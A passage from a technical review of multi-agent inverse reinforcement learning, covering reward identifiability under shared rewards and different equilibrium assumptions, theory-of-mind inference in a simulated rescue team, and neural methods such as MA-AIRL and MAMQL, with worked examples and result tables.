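When each player has five actions, sharing the reward removes 4 unknowns, and choosing actions jointly removes another 16. The only remaining unknown is a constant added to every reward, which never affects behaviour.

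Suppose that in the matching game λ is 0.25, the players act independently, and each takes the first action 98 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the reward for this match is fixed at 1. Red's behaviour mainly shows how much lower the reward would be if red alone switched, and blue's behaviour shows the same for blue. In a general Markov game these would be facts about two different reward functions, but here both concern the shared reward, and together they imply that the two mismatches are worth the same.

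However, the value of the other match remains undetermined. It could be 1 with mismatches worth 0, which are the true values, or −1 with mismatches worth about 0.04. This is because independent players rarely switch at the same time, and their choices depend on what each could gain by switching alone.

The same gap appears when players make no mistakes. If they share a reward and their recorded actions are a Nash equilibrium, neither mismatch can give a higher reward than the recorded match, but the other match could give a reward of 100. An observer can rule this out only if they know that the pair chose the best joint action.

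### Rewards that come later

In a game with several steps, the controller's choices reveal differences in Q-values instead of rewards, so an observer may not know whether the players are rewarded for matching itself or for reaching a later state. Suppose matching earns nothing immediately but takes the players to a state where they collect 1.11 before the run ends. With γ at 0.9, the later reward is worth about 1 at the time of the choice, so the controller behaves as it does in the original game.

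Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full extent of this ambiguity for one agent. A controller of two players is mathematically one agent whose actions are pairs, so their result applies directly:

R(s, a, b) = λ log π(a, b | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′).

For any choice of the function V, this formula gives the only reward that produces the policy π and has V as its value function. To prove this, Cao and colleagues consider the difference between the true value and V in each state. The difference in any state lies between γ times the smallest difference and γ times the largest. Since γ is less than 1, the largest difference cannot be positive and the smallest cannot be negative, so the difference is zero in every state.

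The observer is therefore missing one number per state. In the two-target room, that leaves 225 of the 5,625 reward entries undetermined. For independent players with a shared reward, 3,825 entries are undetermined.

Two sufficiently different environments can again be enough to recover the reward up to a constant, and Cao and colleagues show that two different discount factors can also be enough. In the example above, lowering γ to 0.5 reduces the later reward's value to 0.56 and the probability of each match to 0.32. If the players liked matching for its own sake, the probability would stay at 0.37. With a controller, this method recovers a separate reward for every joint action. In the previous section, where independent players met new partners, a similar condition could guarantee recovering at most the partner-averaged reward.

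### Mistaking independent players for a controller

In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) warns against treating every shared-reward game as a single-agent problem. This treatment is correct for a central planner but fails for players who learn independently, because it leaves out which of several equally good joint actions each player will select.

An observer who makes this mistake can get the reward badly wrong. For example, the independent players who choose the first action 98 per cent of the time, with λ at 0.25, take the second action together less than once in a thousand rounds. An observer who thought a controller had produced this record would infer that the first match is worth 1.92, a mismatch 0.96 and the second match 0. The second match would then seem to be the worst outcome, when it is as good as the first.

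The error is systematic. When players choose independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of their individual probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. In a one-step game, the controller formula therefore always returns a reward that adds one term for red's action to one for blue's. Under such a reward, neither player's best action depends on the other's, so the observer would conclude that the players have no reason to coordinate, whatever game they are playing.

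If the two players' actions are correlated within the same state, independent choice cannot explain them. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) offers a more general test for agents with different objectives and shared linear constraints, such as a group of drones. It uses a linear program to determine whether any set of utility functions would make the recorded behaviour *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no agent could do better without another doing worse. If so, the program returns such utilities. For noisy measurements, the paper adds a statistical test that limits how often it wrongly rejects its starting hypothesis, which can be either coordination or its absence. Passing the linear program shows only that the data are consistent with coordination, since agents may reach an efficient outcome without it.

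### A controller for four traffic lights

Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues (2010), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an early method around a central controller that picks the joint action with the highest weighted sum of the agents' rewards. In their method, these rewards depend only on the state. The method searches for rewards under which each recorded joint action is at least as good as every alternative. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this condition, so the method also maximises the recorded action's margin over the second-best action and penalises large rewards.

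A controller's behaviour depends only on the weighted sum of the players' rewards, so an observer cannot infer from it how the reward is divided. If red got 2 for matching and blue lost 1, a controller that gave them equal weight would behave exactly as if red got 1 and blue got nothing. This doesn't matter in a cooperative task, where there is only one reward to find. With separate rewards, the observer needs other information to divide the total.

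Natarajan and colleagues tested the method on four simulated traffic signals. Each signal had four settings and 81 states, one for each combination of light, medium or heavy traffic across the settings. The four signals together had about 43 million states, too many for one linear program, so they gave the signals equal weight and solved a separate problem for each.

This made the computation manageable but discarded the information in the correlations between signals. Although the method was designed for coordinated agents, the "expert" in this test did not coordinate the signals. It was a separate list of rules for each one, such as turning one direction green whenever its traffic was heavy, so there was probably little information to lose.

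The learner had about 15,000 recorded state-action pairs per signal. Its choices grew closer to the expert's for about the first 8,000, then began to diverge, and the learner kept traffic lower than the expert did. Natarajan and colleagues concluded that it had learned the correct reward function. But the expert followed rules, so there was no expert reward function to compare with the learned one. The learner also chose actions with some randomness, which made it rotate the signals, while the expert let traffic build up in neglected directions. This rotation may explain much of the improvement.

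### Five assumptions about joint play

Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, asked how the inference changes with the observer's assumption about how two agents play. They considered five possibilities:

- In a *utilitarian cooperative strategy*, the agents maximise the sum of their rewards, even if one of them loses by it.
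- In a *coordination equilibrium*, neither gains by deviating, and each gets the most it could get from any joint action.
- In an *adversarial equilibrium*, neither gains by deviating, and neither is hurt if the other deviates.
- In a *utilitarian Nash equilibrium*, the agents play the Nash equilibrium with the highest total reward.
- In a *utilitarian correlated equilibrium*, they play the correlated equilibrium with the highest total. A correlated equilibrium allows their random choices to depend on each other, provided neither gains by departing from its part.

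For the cooperative strategy, Lin and colleagues proved that rewards fit the behaviour exactly when

Q₁(s, π(s)) + Q₂(s, π(s)) ≥ Q₁(s, a, b) + Q₂(s, a, b)

for every state and joint action. This again constrains only the sum. Their method then chooses the rewards that are most probable under a prior distribution, among all those that meet the constraint. It treats the coordination and adversarial equilibria similarly, with different constraints. For the utilitarian Nash and correlated equilibria, it uses a linear program that favours a high total reward and a small gap between the recorded behaviour and full cooperation.

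They tested four of the five on two small grids in which both agents try to get home. The agents have different homes in the first grid and the same home in the second, which has barriers that block a move half the time. An agent gets 1 for reaching home, which ends the game. For the coordination equilibrium, the agents get the reward only if they arrive together, so this is the only version in which they share a reward function.

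The table gives the error in the inferred rewards, first for the grid with separate homes and then for the grid with a common home. The comparison methods are single-agent IRL, which treats the partner as part of the environment, and a method that assumes a Nash equilibrium and infers each agent's reward separately.

| Assumed play | Matching method | One-agent IRL | Separate Nash method |
|---|---|---|---|
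| Cooperative strategy | 0.0015, 0.0002 | 0.061, 0.060 | 0.104, 0.106 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 0.026, 0.026 | 0.409, 0.319 | 0.085, 0.083 |
| Correlated equilibrium | 0.0013, under 0.0001 | 0.287, 0.311 | 0.089, 0.083 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0, 0 | 0.271, 0.283 | 0.104, 0.103 |

Knowing how the agents played helped in every case. The shared-reward version had the largest error of the four, but the methods used different prior information, so the results do not show whether a shared reward is easier or harder to infer.

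The method recovered each agent's own reward almost perfectly. Lin and colleagues had built in the assumption that rewards are mostly zero and depend on reaching home. They also tuned the method's coefficients and gave it the complete policy, with no noise. This information must account for much of the accuracy, because the cooperative constraint does not specify how the total reward is divided.

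A small error in the inferred rewards did not guarantee good play. Lin and colleagues replaced one agent with a new agent trained on the inferred reward, left its partner unchanged and measured the mean squared loss in total value. For the cooperative strategy, the loss was 0.00025 in the grid with a common home but 0.099 in the other grid. In that other grid, the loss was 0.223 for one-agent IRL and 0.197 for the separate Nash method.

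The accuracy also fell quickly when data was missing. In the first grid, which has 72 states, the researchers replaced the recorded behaviour in some states with random choices and inferred the rewards again, assuming a Nash equilibrium. The error rate rose from 0 to 0.052 with one state replaced and to 0.116 with ten, which was worse than the separate Nash method with complete data.

In a test of the adversarial equilibrium on a simplified soccer game, an agent trained on the inferred reward played 5,000 rounds against one that knew its true reward. With the weakest prior, it won none and lost 32 per cent. Adding the information that a shot's chance of success depends only on the shooter's position changed this to 20 per cent won and 25 per cent lost. With better initial guesses about the rewards as well, the two agents were about even.

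### When one player's gain is the other's loss

The soccer game was *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player gained, the other lost. In a zero-sum game, one reward function describes both players even though they want opposite things, so we can use such games to separate the effect of having a single reward function from the effect of cooperating. If the players choose independently, their behaviour again gives |A| + |B| − 2 equations about the reward function.

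*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* makes up for the missing equations by assuming that the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. Each equation is then linear in the d weights. The weights have a unique solution exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank d, which requires d ≤ |A| + |B| − 2. The same condition works for a shared reward in a one-step game, because only the sign of blue's log-probabilities changes, and these are not in the matrix.

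Even one unknown weight can be too many. Suppose an observer of the matching game knows that the reward is some number θ for a match and 0 otherwise. The equation from red's behaviour is

θ (ν(1) − ν(2)) = λ log(μ(1) / μ(2)).

If both players choose at random, both sides of the equation are zero and θ could be anything. If λ is 0.25 and they have settled on taking the first action 98 per cent of the time, the equation gives θ = 1. In the zero-sum version, where red wants to match and blue wants to mismatch, the only quantal response equilibrium is random play, whatever θ and λ are, so the observer can never find θ. Having several equilibria makes a cooperative game harder to predict, but here it helps the observer, because a team that settles on one action reveals that matching is valuable.

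Freihaut and Ramponi also study zero-sum games with rewards that split into one term per player, and find that an observer can determine each term up to a constant. Counting equations gives the same result for a shared split reward in a one-step game, because it has only |A| + |B| − 1 unknowns. But a split reward cannot include any benefit from coordinating, so it cannot represent the matching game.

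When the rank condition fails, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* returns a set of possible weights instead of a single estimate. The set contains all weights below a chosen size that satisfy the equations to within a tolerance. As the number of samples N grows, the tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and the set approaches the true set of feasible weights at a rate of 1/√N.

The paper compares the two situations in simulated one-step games with between 1,000 and a million samples. The estimated weights converged to the true ones in a game with two weights, where the players had four and six actions. They did not do so in a game with six weights and six actions per player, because too many of its ten equations were redundant. In both games, the equilibrium computed from the estimated payoff still converged to the true equilibrium.

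In longer games, the method works backwards from the last step, because finding the reward at one step requires the value of the next. So the reward at a given step is unique only if the rank condition holds at that step and every later one. In a six-step game with four states and five actions per player, raising the number of recorded runs from 10,000 to 100,000 reduced the error in the equilibrium from 0.0071 to 0.0024. The error in the reward fell more slowly, from 2.46 to 1.44.

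## Search and rescue: inferring rewards when teammates are still learning about each other

The methods in the previous sections mostly assume that the players know what to expect from each other, but people who have just met have to guess at each other's goals and revise their guesses as they work. In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) developed MIRL-ToM, a method for inferring each member's rewards from records of such teams. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others. They tested the method on a simulated rescue team whose two members must evacuate victims together.

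The task is a general Markov game, not a strictly cooperative one, because the two team members have different reward functions. Each needs the other's help to evacuate anyone.

### Why equilibrium methods fail here

Suppose a medic has treated a victim and needs a partner's help to carry the victim out. The medic can wait for the partner, or leave and search elsewhere. An evacuation is worth 6 to the medic and a search is worth 3. If the medic knows that the partner will come, waiting is better. If the two have just met and the medic thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the partner will come, waiting is worth only 2 on average, so the medic leaves.

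An equilibrium method assumes that the medic's belief about the partner is correct. If the partner was in fact on the way, an observer using this method would conclude that an evacuation is worth less than 3 to the medic.

The medic may also come to act differently in the same situation, for example by deciding to wait after seeing the partner help twice. A policy that depends only on the recorded state cannot explain both choices because the medic's belief is not part of that state. These problems add to the ambiguity in the stag hunt, where one equilibrium fitted many games. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, had already criticised equilibrium methods for treating people as perfectly rational, and applied a theory-of-mind approach to driving data.

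### Reconstructing what each teammate believed

The first of MIRL-ToM's two phases estimates what each agent believed about its teammate at every step. The analyst lists *reward profiles*, reward functions an agent might plausibly have in the task, and gives each a prior probability. MIRL-ToM then uses Bayesian inverse planning to update the probability of each profile after every recorded action. The update uses action probabilities from PsychSim, a simulator of agents that plan while reasoning about each other.

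For example, suppose a medic thinks an explorer is equally likely to care only about its own tasks, to care only about helping, or to act at random. The medic calls for help and the explorer steps toward it. If the probability of this step is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.17 under the three profiles, the medic's probability that the explorer cares only about helping rises from 0.33 to 0.62. A second such step raises it to 0.84.

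Here the observer uses inverse planning to reconstruct a teammate's beliefs. An agent in the task would have to do the same calculation while it acts, as in the Overcooked case later. Some evidence suggests that people reason this way. In a predator-prey game, *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat* found that people could infer how much an agent valued different features of its environment by watching it, and a Bayesian IRL model explained their inferences. The record of a team's actions does not show what its members expected at the start, so the reconstruction depends on the analyst's list of possibilities and priors.

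### Matching feature counts

The second phase infers each agent's reward separately using *maximum-entropy IRL*, a method originally developed for one agent. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the agent is evacuating a victim or waiting. Adding up a feature over all the steps of a trajectory gives its *feature count*. If φ(ζ) is the list of feature counts for trajectory ζ and θ is the list of weights, the total reward is θ·φ(ζ), and the method assumes that

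P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·φ(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities of all possible trajectories sum to 1. Among all distributions with the same average feature counts, this one has the greatest entropy, which means that it assumes as little as possible beyond those counts.

The method looks for the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability is θ·φ(ζ) − log Z(θ). Raising one weight slightly increases the first term in proportion to that feature's recorded count, and increases log Z(θ) in proportion to its average count under the current weights. The gradient is therefore the difference between the two counts, and each update is

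θ ← θ + α (φ_recorded − φ_simulated),

where α is the step size. For example, suppose the recorded medic evacuates 3 victims and waits 9 times per run, while a simulated medic with the current weights evacuates 1 and waits 12 times. With α at 0.01, the evacuation weight rises by 0.02 and the waiting weight falls by 0.03. The updates stop when the counts match.

With one player, it may be possible to calculate Z exactly. *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration (2024)* did so by dynamic programming when it fitted this model to people playing the cooking game Overcooked alone. Wu and colleagues instead estimate the average counts from 16 simulated runs, in which the agent plans with its current weights while its teammate acts according to the beliefs from the first phase.

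Like Fu and colleagues' method in the stag hunt section, this one handles one agent at a time. But it simulates the teammate from a reward function instead of a recorded policy, so the simulated teammate can respond to situations that aren't in the record.

### The Medic and the Explorer

In Wu and colleagues' task, two agents move around a grid looking for victims whose locations they don't know. Searching a square reveals whether it holds a victim. Triage then makes the victim ready for evacuation. To evacuate the victim, both agents must be on the same square and choose the evacuation action on the same turn.

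The Medic can take every action, including waiting and calling for help. The Explorer can only move, search and evacuate. The Medic's reward depends mostly on evacuations. The Explorer values evacuations most too, but it also values searching and going to the Medic when called.

The researchers generated 16 trajectories of 25 steps each. The agents were Boltzmann-rational, planned two steps ahead and knew each other's rewards exactly. In one run, the Medic called for help at step 4 and the Explorer moved toward it. At step 10 the Medic was waiting, because no found victims were left to treat, while the Explorer kept searching. At step 16 they evacuated a victim together.

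Wu and colleagues then inferred the rewards under four assumptions about what each agent believed about its teammate:

- *Known teammate*: the agent always believes that its teammate has its true reward function.
- *Opposite teammate*: the agent always believes that its teammate has the true reward function with every sign reversed.
- *List with the truth*: the agent updates its beliefs over the true profile, the opposite one and a random one.
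- *List without the truth*: the agent updates its beliefs over a random profile, one with only the task-related weights and one with only the social weights.

When the list included the true profile, the first phase clearly distinguished it from the random profile, and the opposite profile ended with a very low probability. When the list did not include the true profile, the Medic appeared to be mainly task-oriented, while the task and social profiles explained the Explorer's behaviour about equally well.

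### Similar behaviour from different weights

The table shows the weights the method inferred, except under the opposite-teammate assumption, where they did not converge.

| Feature | True weight | Known teammate | List with the truth | List without the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic: distance to a found victim | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Medic: search | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Medic: triage | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
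| Medic: evacuate | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Medic: wait | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Medic: call | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Explorer: distance to a calling Medic | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Explorer: search | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Explorer: evacuate | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

(A positive weight on distance must reward being closer, since the Explorer approaches when the Medic calls.)

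MIRL-ToM inferred an evacuation weight of 0.26 to 0.28 for the Medic, well below the true value of 0.63. Under the true weights, one evacuation is worth as much as 21 turns of waiting, but under the inferred weights it is worth about as much as one turn. The error was just as large when the method was given the Explorer's true reward, so a poor model of the teammate cannot be the main reason for it.

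Even so, agents with the inferred rewards behaved much like the originals. Wu and colleagues measured this by adding up the differences in feature counts and by calculating the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agents' action probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The table gives the Medic's result first.

| Rewards used | Difference in feature counts | Difference in action probabilities |
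|---|---|---|
| True | 2.38, 2.25 | 0, 0 |
| Inferred, known teammate | 4.52, 3.06 | 0.13, 0.02 |
| Inferred, list with the truth | 7.53, 2.13 | 0.10, 0.03 |
| Inferred, list without the truth | 4.50, 1.26 | 0.13, 0.04 |
| Opposite | 30.55, 14.84 | 0.25, 0.32 |

Even the true rewards give a nonzero count difference, because the simulation is random and used only 16 runs. For the Explorer, the inferred rewards matched the recorded counts about as well as the true rewards did. The match was weaker for the Medic, whose action probabilities were about half as far from the truth as those of an agent with opposite goals. Feature counts don't capture some of this error because they don't record timing, and an agent can wait the right number of times but at the wrong moments.

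Matching the counts does ensure a similar total reward, since the total is the sum of each count times its weight. Scored with the true weights, the original Medic earns about 3.68 per run, while a Medic with the inferred weights earns between 3.53 and 3.65, a loss of 1 to 4 per cent. The inferred weights, though wrong, are therefore nearly as good as the true ones for predicting how well this team would do in this task.

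The weights from the list without the truth could fail badly in a different task. Suppose a victim is ready, and the Medic would need three turns to reach it and a fourth to evacuate it. The only alternative is to wait for four turns. The true Medic compares 0.63 for going with 0.12 for waiting, so it goes. With the weights from the list without the truth, it compares 0.28 with 1.04, so it waits.

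Wu and colleagues attribute the difference in weights to the general ambiguity of IRL. In this task, the evacuation weight is especially hard to infer because the number of victims limits the number of evacuations. The original team made 2.97 triages and 2.94 evacuations per run, so it evacuated nearly everyone it treated. Once the weight is high enough to produce that result, raising it further hardly changes the number of evacuations. A Medic who waits a turn too long can still evacuate the victim on the next turn.

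The fitting procedure may have added to the error. All the weights start out equal, and the step size falls by a tenth each round, to about 5 per cent of its original value by the 30th and final round. Weights that the data barely constrain may therefore stay too similar. Random differences between the simulated runs also affect every update, so the weights would keep moving even if they were exactly right.

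### How a wrong model of the teammate affects the result

When the method assumed that each agent believed its teammate had opposite goals, the weights swung back and forth or kept changing until the last round. Wu and colleagues explain that the false belief produced feature counts inconsistent with the record, which caused large weight changes at the next update.

The evacuation rule probably made this unavoidable. Simulated agents with opposite rewards evacuated nobody. A simulated Medic with such a teammate cannot complete an evacuation, whatever its own weights are. The record contains almost three evacuations per run, so the simulated count always falls short and each update pushes the evacuation weight up again.

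This is partly a flaw in the method, which uses the same profile for the Medic's beliefs about the Explorer and for the simulated Explorer's behavior. A real Medic could wrongly expect no help and still get it. A better simulation would have the Medic plan with its mistaken belief while the Explorer followed its recorded policy.

Being certain of the wrong profile prevented the weights from converging. Wu and colleagues instead blame the inclusion of a profile with opposite goals, but the weights converged when the list contained both that profile and the true one. The opposite profile may still have done some harm. It started with a third of the probability, so the simulated teammate would sometimes have worked against the team in the early steps. This may be why the Medic's feature counts were further off with the list that included the true profile than with the one that left it out, although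 Wu and colleagues did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

The inferred rewards depend on the choice of list. The Explorer's evacuation weight was 0.76 with a known teammate, 0.17 with one list and 0.30 with the other. Its most important goal appeared to be evacuating victims, answering calls or searching, depending on what the analyst assumed about the Medic. Yet all three sets of weights reproduced the Explorer's feature counts well, so the analyst could not use a good match to decide which list to trust.

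The list that left out the true reward function was also derived from it. Wu and colleagues made the list's task and social profiles by setting some of the true weights to zero, so the two profiles add up to the true reward function. An analyst studying real people would not have such good candidates. If every profile on a list is poor, Bayes' rule still gives probabilities that sum to 1, so one bad profile may look almost certain. Wu and colleagues suggest adding the inferred rewards to the list and repeating the procedure until the results stop changing. They did not test this, and it could settle on weights that match the behaviour but are wrong.

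### Teammates who did not know each other's goals

MIRL-ToM was designed for agents that are still learning each other's rewards, but the agents in the main test already knew them. Wu and colleagues therefore generated new trajectories in which the agents started out thinking that their teammate was equally likely to have the true, opposite or random profile, and updated their beliefs as they worked. These teams evacuated 2.68 victims per run, compared with 2.94 in the main test, and the Medic called for help 5.88 times, compared with 4.78.

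With the rewards that MIRL-ToM inferred from these trajectories, the feature counts differed from the recorded ones by 2.55 for the Medic and 2.63 for the Explorer, close to what random variation alone produced in the main test. But Wu and colleagues do not report the inferred weights or compare the result with a method that assumes the teammates already know each other's goals. The test therefore shows that MIRL-ToM can reproduce the behaviour of agents who are learning about each other, but not that it succeeded because it modelled their learning.

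In *ToMCAT*, Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio (2025) studied the problem for an agent that has to work with a stranger. They criticised MIRL-ToM and similar methods for relying on fixed profiles or a fixed number of teammates, and for using a Bayesian update that can become intractable in larger teams. Instead, they trained a neural network on 21,000 simulated two-player runs of Overcooked to predict a teammate's next action and whether each of its reward weights was positive, negative or zero.

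The predictions helped when the agent had four earlier recordings with the same type of teammate. It then earned an average team reward of 23.5 per run, compared with 14.2 for an agent that used only its own reward weights. When it had to learn about the teammate during the run, it earned 12.5, less than the other agent, which again earned 14.2.

### From simulated agents to people

Wu and colleagues used only synthetic demonstrations, so they could compare the inferred weights with the true ones. This also made the problem easier, because the analyst knew which features mattered and the demonstrators used the same simulator as the method.

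People may plan differently from the simulated agents. If a human medic waits because a partner will arrive in five turns, an analyst who assumes that people plan only two turns ahead would conclude that the medic likes waiting. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of such assumptions in two single-player tasks, with 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Letting the planning depth vary with the situation raised the share of actions that the model predicted correctly in new episodes from 55 to 65 per cent for crossing and from 63 to 72 per cent for driving.

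Sequeira and Pynadath also worked on a project with human rescue teams in Minecraft. In a paper on that project, *Inferring Player and Team Models in a Minecraft Search-and-Rescue Task*, Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2022) proposed that future work use IRL to group people by their reward functions, for example to separate those who value their own tasks from those who value teamwork. Their artificial adviser instead used Bayesian inference to estimate qualities of the team, such as coordination and motivation.

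Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, reported results from thirteen teams of three people. Teams with this adviser had the best score for collective effort in the programme but the lowest mission scores, though they also tended to start with weaker gaming skills. When the adviser pointed out that someone was ignoring requests, the problem became less frequent in 12 of 18 trials. Some of this improvement may have happened anyway, because the adviser stepped in only after requests had gone unanswered. A reminder to help teammates who were waiting on several requests was followed by an improvement in only 2 of 20 trials.

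*Unveiling the latent dynamics in social cognition with multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning* inferred goals from human cooperation. Its method estimates each agent's values and its beliefs about the other's strategy. In a simulated foraging task, the method recovered the true values and beliefs. The researchers then applied it to people in a cooperative hallway task, where it identified key states without being given the rules. The inferred goals changed as the participants became more skilled. These results are encouraging, but they cannot rule out an error like the one in the Medic's weights because the participants' true rewards are unknown.

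## Neural-network methods: recovering goals and rewards in larger games

The matching-game calculations need a separate entry for every state, and the rescue method needs a person to choose the reward's features in advance. Neither is practical when the state contains the exact positions and speeds of several cars or robots, because almost no state occurs twice. In these cases, researchers represent policies, Q-values and rewards with neural networks, which are adjustable functions that give similar outputs for similar states. The ambiguities described in earlier sections remain, but they are harder to notice because training produces only one of the reward functions that fit the trajectories.

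### A reward inside a classifier

Maximum-entropy IRL requires a sum over all possible trajectories, which no one can compute in a large game. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the sum with a method called MA-AIRL, which trains two networks against each other for each agent. One is a policy q that imitates the recorded agent. The other is a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates the probability that an action came from the record and not from the imitator:

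D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + q(a | s)),

where f is a learned function. Suppose that in some state the recorded agent goes left 80 per cent of the time and the imitator 50 per cent, and that both visit the state equally often. The best estimate for a left move is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 0.62, which requires f to be log 0.8. The imitator then receives f − log q as its reward. This is 0.47 for going left and −0.92 for going right, so it goes left more often. Once it matches the record, D is 0.5 for every action and carries no information, but f is still log 0.8.

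With β at 1, the logarithm of an action's probability is its Q-value minus the value of the state, as in the stag hunt's main equation. To extract a reward from this difference, Yu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is the inferred reward and h is a potential, as in potential-based reward shaping. If h equals the value function, g equals the reward. But splitting f this way does not guarantee that h equals the value function. When the state and action determine the next state, a change in g can offset any change in h and leave f the same.

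MA-AIRL also assumes that the agents play a *logistic stochastic best response equilibrium*. This is defined by a process in which the agents take turns revising their planned actions, each applying the Boltzmann formula to what the others currently plan. The equilibrium is the set of joint-action probabilities that the process settles into after many revisions. Unlike the QRE, it is unique. In a one-step game with a shared reward, it is given by the controller's formula from the matching game, so with β at 1 the players in that game match 73 per cent of the time. Players who choose simultaneously without communicating cannot correlate their actions in this way, so the assumption is wrong for them.

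Yu and colleagues' published algorithm makes little use of such correlations anyway. Its reward network takes the state and the agent's own action as input, but not the partner's action, so it cannot represent a reward for making the same choice as the partner unless the match shows up in a later state.

The experiments tested both the imitators' behaviour and the inferred rewards, using 200 recorded episodes per task. In cooperative navigation, where three agents must reach three landmarks, the imitators scored −47.5, compared with −43.2 for the experts and −391.3 for random play. The inferred rewards had a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with the true ones. In a task where a speaker and a listener cooperate to reach a landmark, the correlation was 0.85. Yu and colleagues did not give the method the information that the agents shared a reward, but the rewards it inferred for them were highly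 correlated with each other.

The competing method, MA-GAIL, had correlations of only 0.56 and 0.61. This is a weak comparison, because MA-GAIL was designed to imitate behaviour and has no separate f. Its only reward signal comes from D, which becomes uninformative as the imitation improves.

### MAMQL: learning the averaged Q-value directly

Training two networks against each other is slow and often unstable. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, replaced the contest with a single loss for each agent. Their method, MAMQL, learns the partner-averaged Q-value from the first section, Q̄(s, a), without first learning Q for every joint action. The agent's policy follows from the Boltzmann formula. With β at 1, the value of a state and the averaged reward are

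V(s) = log Σ exp(Q̄(s, a)) and R̄(s, a) = Q̄(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)],

where E is an average over the partner's action and the next state. Computing this average exactly would mean going through every combination of the other agents' actions, so Haynam and colleagues use the one next state that actually followed. The network for Q̄ is trained to minimise

(1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] − E_record[φ(R̄(s, a))], with φ(x) = x − x²/4.

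The first term lowers the value of the starting state s₀, and the second raises the rewards of recorded actions. A little algebra makes the loss easier to interpret. Over a run, the discounted average of V(s) − γV(s′) equals (1 − γ)V(s₀). If the partners behave as recorded, substituting this gives

−E_record[log π(a | s)] + ¼ E_record[R̄(s, a)²].

The first part measures how badly the policy π predicts the recorded actions. It is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping. The second part distinguishes between these rewards by favouring those close to zero along the recorded path.

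The true reward may look quite different. In the two-target room, the agents walk straight to A and earn 10 with the second move. We can apply potential shaping with a potential of 9 at the start, 10 when both agents are one step from A, and 0 once the run ends. With γ at 0.9, the first move then earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, the second earns 10 − 10 = 0, and standing still at the start earns −0.9. The shaped reward produces the same behaviour as the true one and has a lower loss, but it no longer shows that the agents are rewarded for reaching A.

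MAMQL then trains a second network, R(s, a, b), whose average over the partner's actions must equal R̄(s, a). As in the stag hunt, this gives fewer equations than unknowns. If the partner in the matching game takes the first action 80 per cent of the time, a reward of 0.8 for the first action and 0.2 for the second, regardless of what the partner does, satisfies the constraint exactly.

Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL in three simulated environments:

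- In *Gems*, a red and a blue agent each earn 1 for a gem of their own colour. Purple gems are worth six times as much, but the agents can collect them only when both are standing on purple gems at once.
- In *Overcooked*, two cooks each earn 10 whenever either of them delivers a soup, so the task is fully cooperative.
- At a four-way *intersection*, each of four cars earns 2 for reaching its destination and loses 4 in a collision.

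The table gives the average return of the learned policies. For Gems, this is the mean of the two agents' returns. Behavioural cloning copies recorded actions. IQ-Learn is the single-agent method that MAMQL builds on, and its joint version gives each agent's Q-network the actions of all agents.

| Method | Gems | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| Behavioural cloning | 4.45 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
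| IQ-Learn, separate agents | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| IQ-Learn, joint version | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |

MAMQL earned nearly as much reward as the experts in Gems and at the intersection, but only about half as much in Overcooked. It converged in 4,000 to 13,000 episodes, compared with 31,000 to 45,000 for joint IQ-Learn. In Gems, agents trained with joint IQ-Learn went only for purple gems, while the MAMQL agents also picked up their own gems on the way.

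The researchers also checked the inferred reward, and report a mean squared error 3 to 300 times lower than the baselines'. This does not establish that the inferred reward was informative, because if a pair delivers one soup in 50 steps, a network that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of only 2. Mean squared error also penalises harmless rescaling and shaping of the reward. In Gems, the experts had trained with an extra reward for approaching purple gems, so their behaviour may not have been optimal for the game's own reward.

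### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

MA-UITD, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues developed for animal recordings, works *offline*, from a fixed set of trajectories. MA-AIRL and MAMQL generate new runs during training, which requires a simulator, and no accurate simulator of a mouse exists.

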